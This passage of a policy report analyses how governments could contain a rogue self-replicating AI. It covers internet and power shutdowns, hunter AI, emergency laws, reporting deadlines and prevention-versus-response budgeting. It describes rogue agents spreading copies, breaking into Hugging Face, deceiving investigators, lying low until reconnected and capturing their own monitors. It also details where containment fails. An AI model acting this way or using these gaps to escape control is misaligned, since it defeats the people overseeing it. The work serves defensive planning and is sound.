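The strongest part of each pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown time to recover after each one.

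The pulses might do more damage to power grids than to data centres. Damaging the grids would deprive the AI of electricity, but it would also cripple the people fighting it. The AI might still recover from backups or control robots shielded against the pulses. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. If defenders know where the AI is running, they would do less damage by cutting power to that data centre cluster or region.

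### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer's second option is meant to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. There are three ways to attempt it.

The first targets routing. The internet consists of many separate networks, which constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest "backbone" providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control most of these companies at the same time, including many abroad. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller networks.

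The second way targets the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this more feasible. But other servers keep copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names, so this measure might hurt people more than the AI.

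The third way is to physically disconnect cables. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect them all in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

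A partial shutdown could be useful because model weights are large files. If it reduced a copy's connection from 100 megabits a second to one, sending a one-terabyte model would take three months instead of 22 hours. Short messages between existing copies would still get through. Gruetzemacher also thinks that disrupting an AI doesn't require a complete shutdown, but expects the AI to keep spreading to some extent.

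Shutting down the internet would cause enormous collateral damage because payments, industrial controls, public safety and military operations all depend on it. AI services do too, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is coming to rely on AI faster than anyone is making that reliance safe. A shutdown that was tolerable in 2025 could therefore be much more harmful a few years later.

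Vermeer concludes that the technical barriers are formidable and that the shutdown would be unlikely to work fully. At best, it would contain the AI, and people would then have to organise the search for every copy without using the internet.

### AI that hunts the rogue system

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would break into computers, multiply and run useless calculations, leaving less processing power for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would spread to infected computers, find the rogue system and delete it.

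Both the vermin and the hunter would need to be skilled hackers. Vermeer thinks defenders could probably build programs with that skill, since the rogue AI would have shown that it was possible. Keeping control of programs designed to spread and fight would be harder. People would want an off switch for the vermin, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Strict limits on the hunter's behaviour might cause it to lose to an opponent that has none, but without them it could become a second rogue AI.

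A rogue AI may have to run on whatever machines it can steal or rent, while defenders could give the hunter whole data centres. If fighting strength depends mainly on computing power, this advantage could make up for the limits on the hunter's behaviour.

Vermeer expects these hunter programs to damage infrastructure less than the other two options would, and thinks they are more likely to work, but they remain highly speculative. If defenders combined the measures, they would have to release the programs before shutting down the internet, because the programs need a network to spread.

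Vermeer argues that prevention should come first because all three options are weak. The study supports this conclusion for a powerful AI that has already spread worldwide, but Vermeer deliberately excluded local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that would require long negotiations during the crisis. Vermeer adds that countries that had planned together beforehand would have better options, because each could act quickly on its own territory.

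### Lifting a shutdown

Shutting down power or networks leaves the AI's files in place, so Gruetzemacher warns against restoring service before the AI is completely eradicated. Many computers automatically restart the programs they were running before a power cut, which could include the rogue AI.

Finding most of the copies only postpones the problem. Suppose there were 1,000 copies before the shutdown and the population doubles every three days when free to spread. If defenders miss ten copies, the population returns to 1,000 about 20 days after service is restored, and if they miss one, it takes about 30 days. Missing one copy instead of ten therefore gains defenders only ten days, unless they also find that last copy or make the computers harder to break into before the population recovers.

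The second attempt could also go worse for the defenders. They would have used up some of their food and fuel, and the public might not accept another shutdown. The AI would have seen what they shut down the first time and could avoid depending on it.

Officials can reduce this risk by lifting one measure while keeping another. Gruetzemacher suggests that if they have cut the power, they could disable the networks before restoring it, so that each machine starts up in isolation. Data centres could also have a "safe mode" that starts only the functions needed to check for a rogue system. Staff could then reconnect the machines in small groups as they cleared them. This would also help the grid, since NERC warns that large data centre loads can cause problems if they return too abruptly.

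Gruetzemacher thinks hunter AI would be more useful at this stage than during containment, because hunter AI cannot quickly cut a rogue system off from its resources. With the networks down, staff would have to install it on each machine or group of machines separately. A rogue AI still running in confinement might try to deceive the investigators or persuade them to let it out.

The surest remedy is to keep some of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Power could return while consumer devices and other computers stayed disconnected and governments gradually replaced the old computers and network equipment. But a contained AI would probably keep quiet, and the longer it did, the more tempting it would be to reconnect the old equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would replace all of it unless the incident had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

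## National emergency plans and legal powers

A data centre's owner can switch off its machines, but most wider shutdowns need an official with the legal power to order them. Governments have had emergency plans for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks for decades. Their plans for rogue AI are newer and much less detailed, and they specify more clearly when companies must report an incident than when officials must act on the report.

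### No agreed threshold

In a July 2025 RAND study of emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues found that governments had no common way to recognise a loss of control. They also found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to one or which warning signs mattered most. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders, and an open-weight model might have nobody monitoring it at all. Companies' safety frameworks also differed on when to escalate a problem. Disagreement about what would count as an emergency makes it hard to set a threshold for responding.

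Legal definitions of loss of control can also be too broad to be useful as triggers for emergency powers. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal whose definition includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. A coding agent that deletes a database after being told not to would meet that definition, so officials who relied on it would face emergencies constantly. Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions encourage "crying wolf", which could lead people to dismiss the threat as speculative. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, however, officials would have to wait until regaining control was extremely costly.

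Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They also recommend that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider compulsory reporting. A usable threshold would probably be an event that staff can observe, such as a model's weights leaving the company's network without permission. Officials could then act without first agreeing that control had been lost.

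### Measures to prepare in advance

Apollo Research's playbook, by Stix and colleagues, concentrates on where a system is used, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, because operators can control these today and nobody can yet say reliably which abilities or motives would cause a loss of control. A water company that wanted to use an AI agent, for example, would first ask how a failure might spread to connected systems. It would then ask whether the agent needs internet access, and give it only the permissions the job requires. Staff would also have to be ready for a future agent that tries to persuade them to grant more.

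For cases that prevention misses, Stix and colleagues want emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect, alongside constant monitoring by people and AI. They expect these measures to be needed permanently, because even a well-aligned system could malfunction.

Gruetzemacher's three severity classes are more specific about the response. Each class has one set of measures for accidents and another for a hostile AI:

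| Class | Accident | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI that counters the rogue system |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
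| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of infrastructure that crosses borders | Shutdown of power and factories, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher argues that engineers can install circuit breakers for accidents now, with fairly little political difficulty. Measures against a hostile AI need the kind of authorisation governments use for national security, because leaders would be deciding how much harm to inflict on their own people.

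Circuit breakers are meant to reset quickly, so responders who mistake a hostile AI for an accident may restore service too soon, much as OpenAI's staff did after the software crash in early July.

### What four governments have prepared

The United States has a general plan for cyberattacks, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes a draft update from December 2024, which was open for public consultation until February 2025. In a major incident, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate the federal response. The FBI would investigate and counter the attacker, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would help the victims.

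The draft includes a six-level scale. Level 0, or "white", is for unconfirmed or insignificant incidents. At level 3, officials expect a measurable effect on areas such as public safety or the economy, and level 5, or "black", means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. The scale suits attacks whose harm grows roughly in proportion to the attacker's control of the victim's systems. A rogue AI that was quietly copying itself might rate no higher than level 1 in the weeks when it was easiest to stop, because it had not yet hurt anyone.

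Officials may lose more time once they act. Matthews cites 2022 guidance in which CISA warned of confusion, failed communications and lost evidence in the first two days after a cyberattack. A two-day delay would miss a deadline like the 40-hour one in the invented example at the start.

UK ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, though ministers can make new ones. These powers could reach a data centre in Britain, but they would be little use against copies of a rogue AI on computers abroad. A 2026 review by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined the gaps in how the UK government governs loss-of-control risks. Gruetzemacher cites it among the few studies of the subject.

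China has gone furthest in listing AI among national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). In September 2025, a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for companies that provide generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

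But Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules are mostly about harmful content and ordinary security. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit in advance to safeguards that apply once a model becomes dangerously capable. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The November 2025 version of their paper was titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, but nearly all of what they propose would happen before an emergency. Gruetzemacher's complaint that researchers neglect response applies even to work on emergency preparedness.

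The European Union relies on its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. It lists loss of control as one of four catastrophic risks. Developers are expected to estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk level they have defined, so that the authorities can prepare. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have less reason to delay it for legal review.

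### Reporting deadlines and a real incident

California was the first US state to require incident reports from leading AI developers. Its law, SB 53, requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent (analysis for the California State Assembly, 2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases on to Congress (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026).

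The table applies each deadline to the 27 June alert that led OpenAI's staff to the agents' messages. The last column shows how much a population of rogue copies would grow before the deadline if it doubled every three days.

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Report due | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | In force | 24 hours | 28 June | 1.3 times |
| EU code, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary | 2 days | 29 June | 1.6 times |
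| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | 30 June | 2 times |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary | 5 days | 2 July | 3 times |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days | 4 July | 5 times |
| SB 53, other incidents | In force | 15 days | 12 July | 32 times |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. A 15-day report would have been due the day after the break-in, whereas a 72-hour report would have reached officials 11 days before it. If the number of agents doubled every day and a half instead, it would grow fourfold in 72 hours and about a thousandfold in 15 days.

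These dates make the rules look more effective than they are, because OpenAI might not have had to report anything in June. As enacted, SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The EU's two-day deadline applies only after serious disruption has occurred. OpenAI's on-call staff also thought the test could safely continue, so they probably would not have reported it as an emergency under any rule. A deadline also doesn't help when a company has noticed nothing, as at Anthropic between April and late July.

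If the deadlines had run from the alert on 19 July, a 72-hour report would have been due on 22 July, while OpenAI was still searching for running versions of its research model. A 15-day report would have been due on 3 August, five days after the search ended. Officials could use the later report to improve the rules or warn other companies, but it would arrive too late to help stop the agents.

### Powers to order a shutdown

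The US government has already restricted a leading model in a hurry. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). LawAI, which publishes commentary on AI law, says a security weakness had apparently caught the government by surprise. The government had to improvise with powers that were not designed for AI and may not have been lawful, and the company got no due process, according to LawAI. The episode shows that officials can act against a cooperative company without new legislation, but not what they could do about a model that had left the company's computers.

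Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a purpose-built power on 23 July, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It would work as follows:

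1. The company must always be able to stop the model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts.
2. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and may then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, keeps the weights and records as evidence, and warns its users.
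4. Government inspectors check that the company has complied.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision, though exercises and the June alert suggest this step would take longest. By comparison, OpenAI's new pause rule gives the company's own staff 30 minutes.

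The bill might not have applied to the July attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. And it covers technology that a company makes available to others, whereas most of the July activity came from an unreleased research model. The printed text dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so Lieu and Moran could not have drafted it with the attack in mind. Lieu has since cited the attack as a reason to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

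California may act before Congress does. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for new laws that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified procedures for carrying it out. They would also let the state cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

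A day later, three members of Congress from both parties released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". By 4 December, the outline had become a discussion draft, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it with two rivals:

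| Bill | Main approach | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or public use | Both parties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations assess models, with no binding federal safety standards | Democrat; the original Republican co-sponsor has not formally joined |
| MONITOR Act | Companies need a licence to release an advanced model | Democrat |

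All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place. Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI systems improve. Its emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the act's biggest problem. If the length of tasks that agents can complete alone keeps doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

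Congress has passed none of these bills. Any still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Even if the proposed laws passed, an emergency order to a developer would work only on copies the developer controls. Such an order could have ended the July attack sooner if officials had known whose agents were responsible, but finding that out took about a week. For a hostile system that runs its own weights on rented machines, Gruetzemacher's Class 1 calls for orders to cloud providers and network companies, probably in several countries.

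### Mistaken orders and late ones

Shutting down a widely used model by mistake would hurt the people who depend on it. Hospitals and utilities may have built it into their work, and security teams may be using it to respond to the incident that prompted the order. Hugging Face's staff faced a similar problem in July when commercial models refused to help them. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version before shutting it off, either of which would reduce this damage.

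A government could also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company whose leaders had criticised it. The bill's broad triggers make this easier because they include any loss of control, defined as an AI system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. By contrast, *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the emergency power in the original FRONTIER Act required a catastrophic risk, such as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. That power would be harder to abuse, but officials might also struggle to prove that a quiet escape met the standard in time to stop it.

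A very large company might disobey an order to shut down a model. The AI Kill Switch Act caps the fine for doing so at $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from the model would lose less money by paying the fine than by shutting it down, unless the Attorney General persuaded a court to intervene.

If officials weigh a shutdown's cost against the loss it could prevent, they should order cheap shutdowns quickly. Suppose pausing one model for two days costs $300 million and could prevent a loss of $30 billion. A 1% chance of that loss would then be enough to justify the pause. But if officials always acted at 1%, 99 of every 100 pauses would be false alarms, and companies and courts would probably stop cooperating long before the hundredth. The comparison leaves out this loss of trust, so in practice officials would need either evidence that the chance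 is higher than 1% or a pause that costs much less than $300 million.

Orders to pause an AI system could expire after a day or two unless officials justify renewing them. This would make pauses less disruptive and limit how long an official could use a pretext to harm a company. Short orders would work well for a model on its developer's own computers, where the weights stay in place and staff can inspect them during the pause. They would be dangerous for a system that had escaped, because a hidden copy could remain hidden until the order expired. The law would need a separate order for escaped systems that stays in force until investigators have searched for the remaining copies, with a judge or legislature reviewing it during the search.

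## Dividing effort between prevention and response under uncertainty

Emergency powers, food reserves and hardened computers take money, staff and political attention that governments could use to keep dangerous systems from escaping. The best way to divide a limited budget depends on how likely each threat is and how much each measure would reduce it, and nobody knows either with much confidence. People who deal with floods and invasive pests face a similar choice, and some of their methods apply here.

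### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and recover. Work done in advance to limit damage, such as hardening, can count as part of the response layer. A threat causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so its probability is

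p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 20%, so their product, p, is 2%. Halving any one of them cuts p to 1%, so planners should ask which of the three they can halve the most times with their budget. Comparing reductions in percentage points would mislead them, because taking 10 points off c halves p, while taking 10 points off g only reduces it to 1.6%.

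A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, there may be little anyone can do to keep the damage from becoming global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Someone who thinks there would be no time to respond to a rogue AI believes that g, the probability of the damage becoming global, is close to 100%, and by this rule is right to spend nothing on response.

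Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on every layer when each has a decent chance of working, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. They add that this applies mainly to large budgets, since a small budget may not cover all the cheap improvements to even one layer.

An AI that improved itself unexpectedly fast and killed people to stop them interfering might gain power in one large step, leaving few chances to respond. A deliberate attacker can also anticipate how survivors plan to hold out. Threats that spread in many small steps, as epidemics do, give defenders more chances, and an early response can achieve far more than a late one.

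### Making a loss less likely or less severe

In a 1972 paper, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker made a related distinction between "self-protection", which is spending that makes a loss less likely, and "self-insurance", which is spending that makes it smaller. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply these terms to whole countries, which usually cannot buy insurance from anyone else.

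In one hypothetical example, an island floods every other year. Dikes 6 feet high would reduce this to one year in six, and dikes 15 feet high to one year in eleven. The islanders can also store food. To have 100 pounds for each flood, they must save 100 pounds in each dry year without dikes, 20 with the lower dikes, and 10 with the higher ones. The dikes therefore reduce both how often floods occur and how much food the islanders must save each dry year.

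Prevention that halves the chance of a disaster reduces the expected loss as much as a response that halves the damage. A 10% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion, and either measure brings it down to $50 billion. But if prevention fails, the country suffers the full loss on top of the money it spent, so a very cautious government may prefer to spend on response.

That reasoning does not extend to extinction, because nothing can compensate people for it afterwards. Cook and Graham point out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers things with a market price, and economists lacked a similar theory for irreplaceable ones. Shutting down a swarm of clumsy agents is self-insurance, since it limits the damage from an outbreak that has already begun. But if the swarm could have gone on to kill everyone, shutting it down also makes extinction less likely, so it can be compared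 with prevention on the same basis.

### Mussels, rats and rushes

Ecologists have used real costs to compare preventing biological invasions with responding to them. An invasive species resembles a replicating AI in some ways, since it arrives from outside, multiplies and is hard to remove once it has spread.

*An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (Leung, Lodge and colleagues, 2002) studies zebra mussels, which clog the water pipes of power plants. Boats carry the mussels between lakes, so inspectors and public education can slow their spread. Nobody can clear an infested lake, but a plant can poison the mussels in its own pipes. One treatment costs about $1.6 million and kills 95% of them. The plant in the study would do best to repeat it every September.

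Of 95 Michigan lakes at risk, 44% became infested within seven years, or about 0.7% a month. Leung and colleagues calculated that cutting this risk by a tenth at one lake with a power plant would be worth up to $324,000 a year, which implies a cost of about $39 million for each invasion. By comparison, the US Fish and Wildlife Service distributed $825,000 in 2001 to prevent and control all invasive water species in all US lakes. Leung and colleagues counted only damage to industry and concluded that prevention was underfunded.

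Leung and colleagues also analyzed a hypothetical lake. Over 25 years, the best plan included prevention but did not reduce the risk to zero, because removing the remaining risk cost more than it was worth. Over five years, the best plan was to spend nothing on prevention or control. An official who will leave office within five years may likewise decide to spend nothing on rogue AI, because their time horizon is similarly short.

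*Protecting islands from pest invasion* (Moore, Rout and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways to protect Barrow Island, off Western Australia, from black rats. Quarantine keeps rats from arriving, and surveillance finds them early enough to eradicate. The best plan rarely included both. Surveillance was the better choice only if it was considerably more cost-effective than quarantine and early detection saved a lot of money. Quarantine was better when even a few rats would cause large costs, or when eradication was difficult.

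If the island's budget is modest or one measure is clearly better value, this is consistent with the advice to spend on every layer, despite the apparent contradiction. The condition about a few rats matters most for AI, because a single copy that could release a pathogen would be like a pest that ruins the island on the day it arrives.

*Allocating biosecurity resources between preventing, detecting, and eradicating island invasions* (Rout, Moore and colleagues, 2011) added removal as a third option alongside prevention and surveillance. Prevention or surveillance was more cost-effective while rats were absent, but once they were widespread, it was sometimes best to give up on eradication. That means accepting a known amount of damage, whereas a rogue AI left running might improve or find help, so defenders would need much better evidence before they stopped looking for it.

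Defenders also have to divide response money between searching and removing. In simulations of flowering rush, a water plant, *Balancing Monitoring and Management in the Adaptive Management of an Invasive Species* found that managers should usually put maximum effort into removal and only moderate effort into detection. Searching each stretch of river less thoroughly left them time to clear more stretches. For rogue AI, detection should probably get more effort than removal, because closing an account takes little work once someone has found it.

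### Two hazards and one budget

In the layered model, a g of 50% could mean that a response has an even chance of stopping each threat, or that it always stops half of all threats and never stops the rest. In the second case, more spending on response achieves nothing. As the sorted scenarios suggest, rogue AI is probably a mixture of threats that leave time to respond and threats that do not, so it helps to model them separately.

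Suppose hazard A leaves a response window and hazard B leaves none. Without any defences, each has some chance of causing a catastrophe. Defenders have 2 units of money and spend x on prevention and y on response. The total risk, for small probabilities, is

risk = A × e^(−x − 3y) + B × e^(−x)

Prevention appears in both parts because it can stop either hazard from arising. Response appears only in the part for hazard A, where each unit has three times the effect of a unit of prevention. Halving either hazard takes about 0.69 units of prevention, though hazard A can also be halved with about 0.23 units of response. The numbers are invented, but Leung and colleagues use the same kind of curve for preventing invasions.

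Since x is 2 − y, the risk becomes

e^(−2) × (A × e^(−2y) + B × e^y)

Moving money from prevention to response reduces hazard A and increases hazard B. The best split is where these two effects balance, at

y = ln(2A / B) / 3

If A is 10% and B is 5%, then y is ln(4)/3, or about 0.46, which leaves 1.54 for prevention. The table keeps A at 10% and varies B.

| Hazard B | Best response budget | Risk at best split | Risk with prevention alone | Risk with response alone |
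|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.77 | 0.12% | 1.4% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.55% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.46 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 0 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 20% |

When hazard B is 5%, defenders who spend everything on response almost eliminate hazard A but leave all of hazard B, so the remaining risk is 5.0%. Spending everything on prevention reduces both hazards and brings the risk down to 2.0%, and the best split lowers it only slightly further, to 1.6%. When B is 1%, there is much less risk that only prevention can reduce, so the defenders should spend half their money on response. In that case, even response alone leaves less risk than prevention alone.

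The best amount to spend on response does not depend on the total budget, as long as the budget covers it. With hazard A at 10% and hazard B at 5%, defenders should put their first 0.46 units into response and the rest into prevention. At first, response reduces risk twice as fast as prevention, because it acts only on hazard A but is three times as effective per unit, while prevention acts on both hazards, which total 15%. After 0.46 units, hazard A has shrunk enough that each further unit reduces risk more if spent on prevention.

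Response has to be more effective per unit than prevention to get any money at all. If it is k times as effective against hazard A, it deserves a share only when

k > 1 + B / A

To be the better choice, response must be more than 1.5 times as effective as prevention when B is 5%, and more than 1.1 times as effective when B is 1%. If the two are equally effective, prevention is always better because each unit of effort spent on it also reduces hazard B. Moore, Rout and colleagues found much the same for rats, where surveillance had to be considerably more cost-effective than quarantine.

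Nobody has measured k for rogue AI. It is probably high for simple steps, such as deciding in advance who may order a shutdown, and low for global measures, such as disconnecting the internet.

### When cheap measures run out

The model assumes that every unit of prevention cuts the risk by the same proportion. In reality, a developer would close the obvious security holes first and then move on to much harder work. If each unit of prevention after the first had half the effect, the best response budget with B at 5% would rise from 0.46 to 0.77. Response has its own cheap steps, though, and a country that had already taken them would have less reason to shift money to response.

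Some measures help with both prevention and response. Monitoring that reads agents' reasoning can catch an escape before it happens and shorten the time to detect one that succeeds. Suppose each unit spent on such a measure did 70% as much as a unit of prevention and also 70% as much as a unit of response. Spending the whole budget on it would cut the risk to 1.3%, compared with 1.6% for the best mix of specialised measures. Defenders should therefore look for measures that help with both before deciding how to split the rest of the budget.

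Other measures strengthen one layer but weaken the other. Releasing a model's weights may give defenders a useful tool, but it also gives that tool to anyone who wants to launch a rogue system.

### Failures that get through both layers

Multiplying the failure rates of prevention and response can make defences look stronger than they are. If each fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, 1% of threats get past both. But suppose half of prevention's failures have a cause that also defeats the response, for instance because an agent has taken over the system that monitors it. Then 5% of threats get through for that reason alone, and the total is 5.5%. Halving the rate of these shared failures would bring the total down to 3%, whereas halving the response's failure rate in the other cases would only bring it to 5.25%.

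This has a large effect on the two-hazard model. If half of hazard A's cases would also defeat the response, they belong with hazard B, so A falls to 5% and B rises to 10%. The best response budget then drops from 0.46 to zero. If only a fifth of A's cases would defeat the response, the best budget would be 0.28. Defenders can avoid some shared failures by running the alarm and the shutdown controls on separate equipment that agents cannot reach. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly warn against storing the plan for a power cut on computers.

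Events that have nothing to do with AI can weaken the layers too. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway that was also being used for taxiing. Planes normally use separate taxiways, but a terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted so many planes to the airport that the taxiways were full. Similarly, if a rogue AI escaped during a war, governments might have stopped sharing information and emergency staff might be busy.

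### When a safety net makes people careless

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because something protects them from the consequences. A developer that expects governments to contain any escape may spend less on preventing one. Officials may also be more willing to approve a dangerous model if they have rehearsed shutting it down.

Suppose each unit of response leads developers to cut one unit of prevention. Defenders who kept to the original plan, with 0.46 units of response, would then face a risk of 2.6%, higher than the 2.0% they would face with no response. If developers cut half a unit instead, some response would still be worthwhile, but the best amount would fall to 0.23 units.

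Ihori and McGuire show that a government's own insurance can lead it to neglect prevention. In their model, one department stores food as insurance against floods and another builds dikes to prevent them. If the stockpile is cheap enough to make up for a flood completely, the dike department sees no harm left to prevent and stops building. It overlooks that dikes make the stockpile cheaper. Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard" and conclude that governments tend to pay too much attention to insurance and too little to risk reduction.

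According to Gruetzemacher's review of the literature, response is more neglected than prevention in AI, so the warning about neglecting prevention applies more to the future than the present. A better-known stockpile and a tested shutdown plan could still change how officials think about an approval.

A safety net need not make people careless if someone can see how hard they try to avoid a loss. An insurer that can see this, for example, can charge careful customers less. Governments could likewise place evaluators inside AI companies and charge careless developers a larger share of the cost of emergency preparations.

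### The value of knowing which threat is real

Suppose defenders think hazard B is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Their best plan is to act as though it were 3%, which gives a risk of about 1.15%. If they learned the true figure before spending anything, the average risk would be 1.08%. Learning it would be worth only about 3% of the budget, because the best plans for 1% and 5% are fairly similar.

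Now suppose hazard B is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, a gap closer to the one in the debate over rogue AI. Without further evidence, the best plan leaves a risk of 2.6%. If defenders knew which value was correct, they would spend almost everything on response in one case and everything on prevention in the other, and the average risk would be 2.1%. That knowledge would be worth about a tenth of the budget.

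Research is most valuable when its result would change how effort is divided between prevention and response. Tests of how long an agent's copies survive on a network with active defenders could change that division, as could measurements of whether capabilities arrive in small steps or large jumps. A test that only confirms that agents can copy themselves under easy conditions would now change it very little.

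The answer also has to arrive early enough to act on. Courbage, Peter and colleagues use "precaution" in *Prevention and Precaution* to mean acting on limited evidence when better evidence may come later. A precautionary developer might delay releasing a model's weights, because it can still release them next year but can never take them back. Precaution also applies to response, since a government that waits for proof before it stocks food or installs shutdown switches may have neither in place when the proof arrives.

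### The case for leaning towards prevention

Prevention does not depend on having time to respond, so defenders can use it without knowing whether a threat will leave them that time. Defenders may also overestimate how well their response works, because it has mostly been used against weak systems and simple failures. A capable attacker would study the response and try to defeat it. If it succeeded, defenders would not have time to respond in cases where they were relying on having it.

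Uncertainty about hazard B also favours prevention, because relying too much on response adds more risk than neglecting it. If defenders plan for a hazard of 1% when it is really 20%, they spend half their budget on response and face a risk of 7.5% instead of the 4.1% under the best plan, an increase of about 3.5 percentage points. If they plan for 20% when it is really 1%, they neglect response and face 1.5% instead of 0.55%, an increase of less than one point. The first mistake leads to more expected deaths, although the second is worse in proportion, since it almost triples the risk.

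### The case for leaning towards response

The argument for response starts from what defenders have already spent. If they have spent 2 units on prevention and nothing on response, with B at 5%, spending another 0.1 units on prevention would reduce the risk from 2.03% to 1.84%, while spending it on response would reduce the risk to 1.68%. Even someone who strongly believes prevention deserves most of the total could therefore want the next dollar to go to response, provided that some threats leave time to act and the cheap preparations haven't been made.

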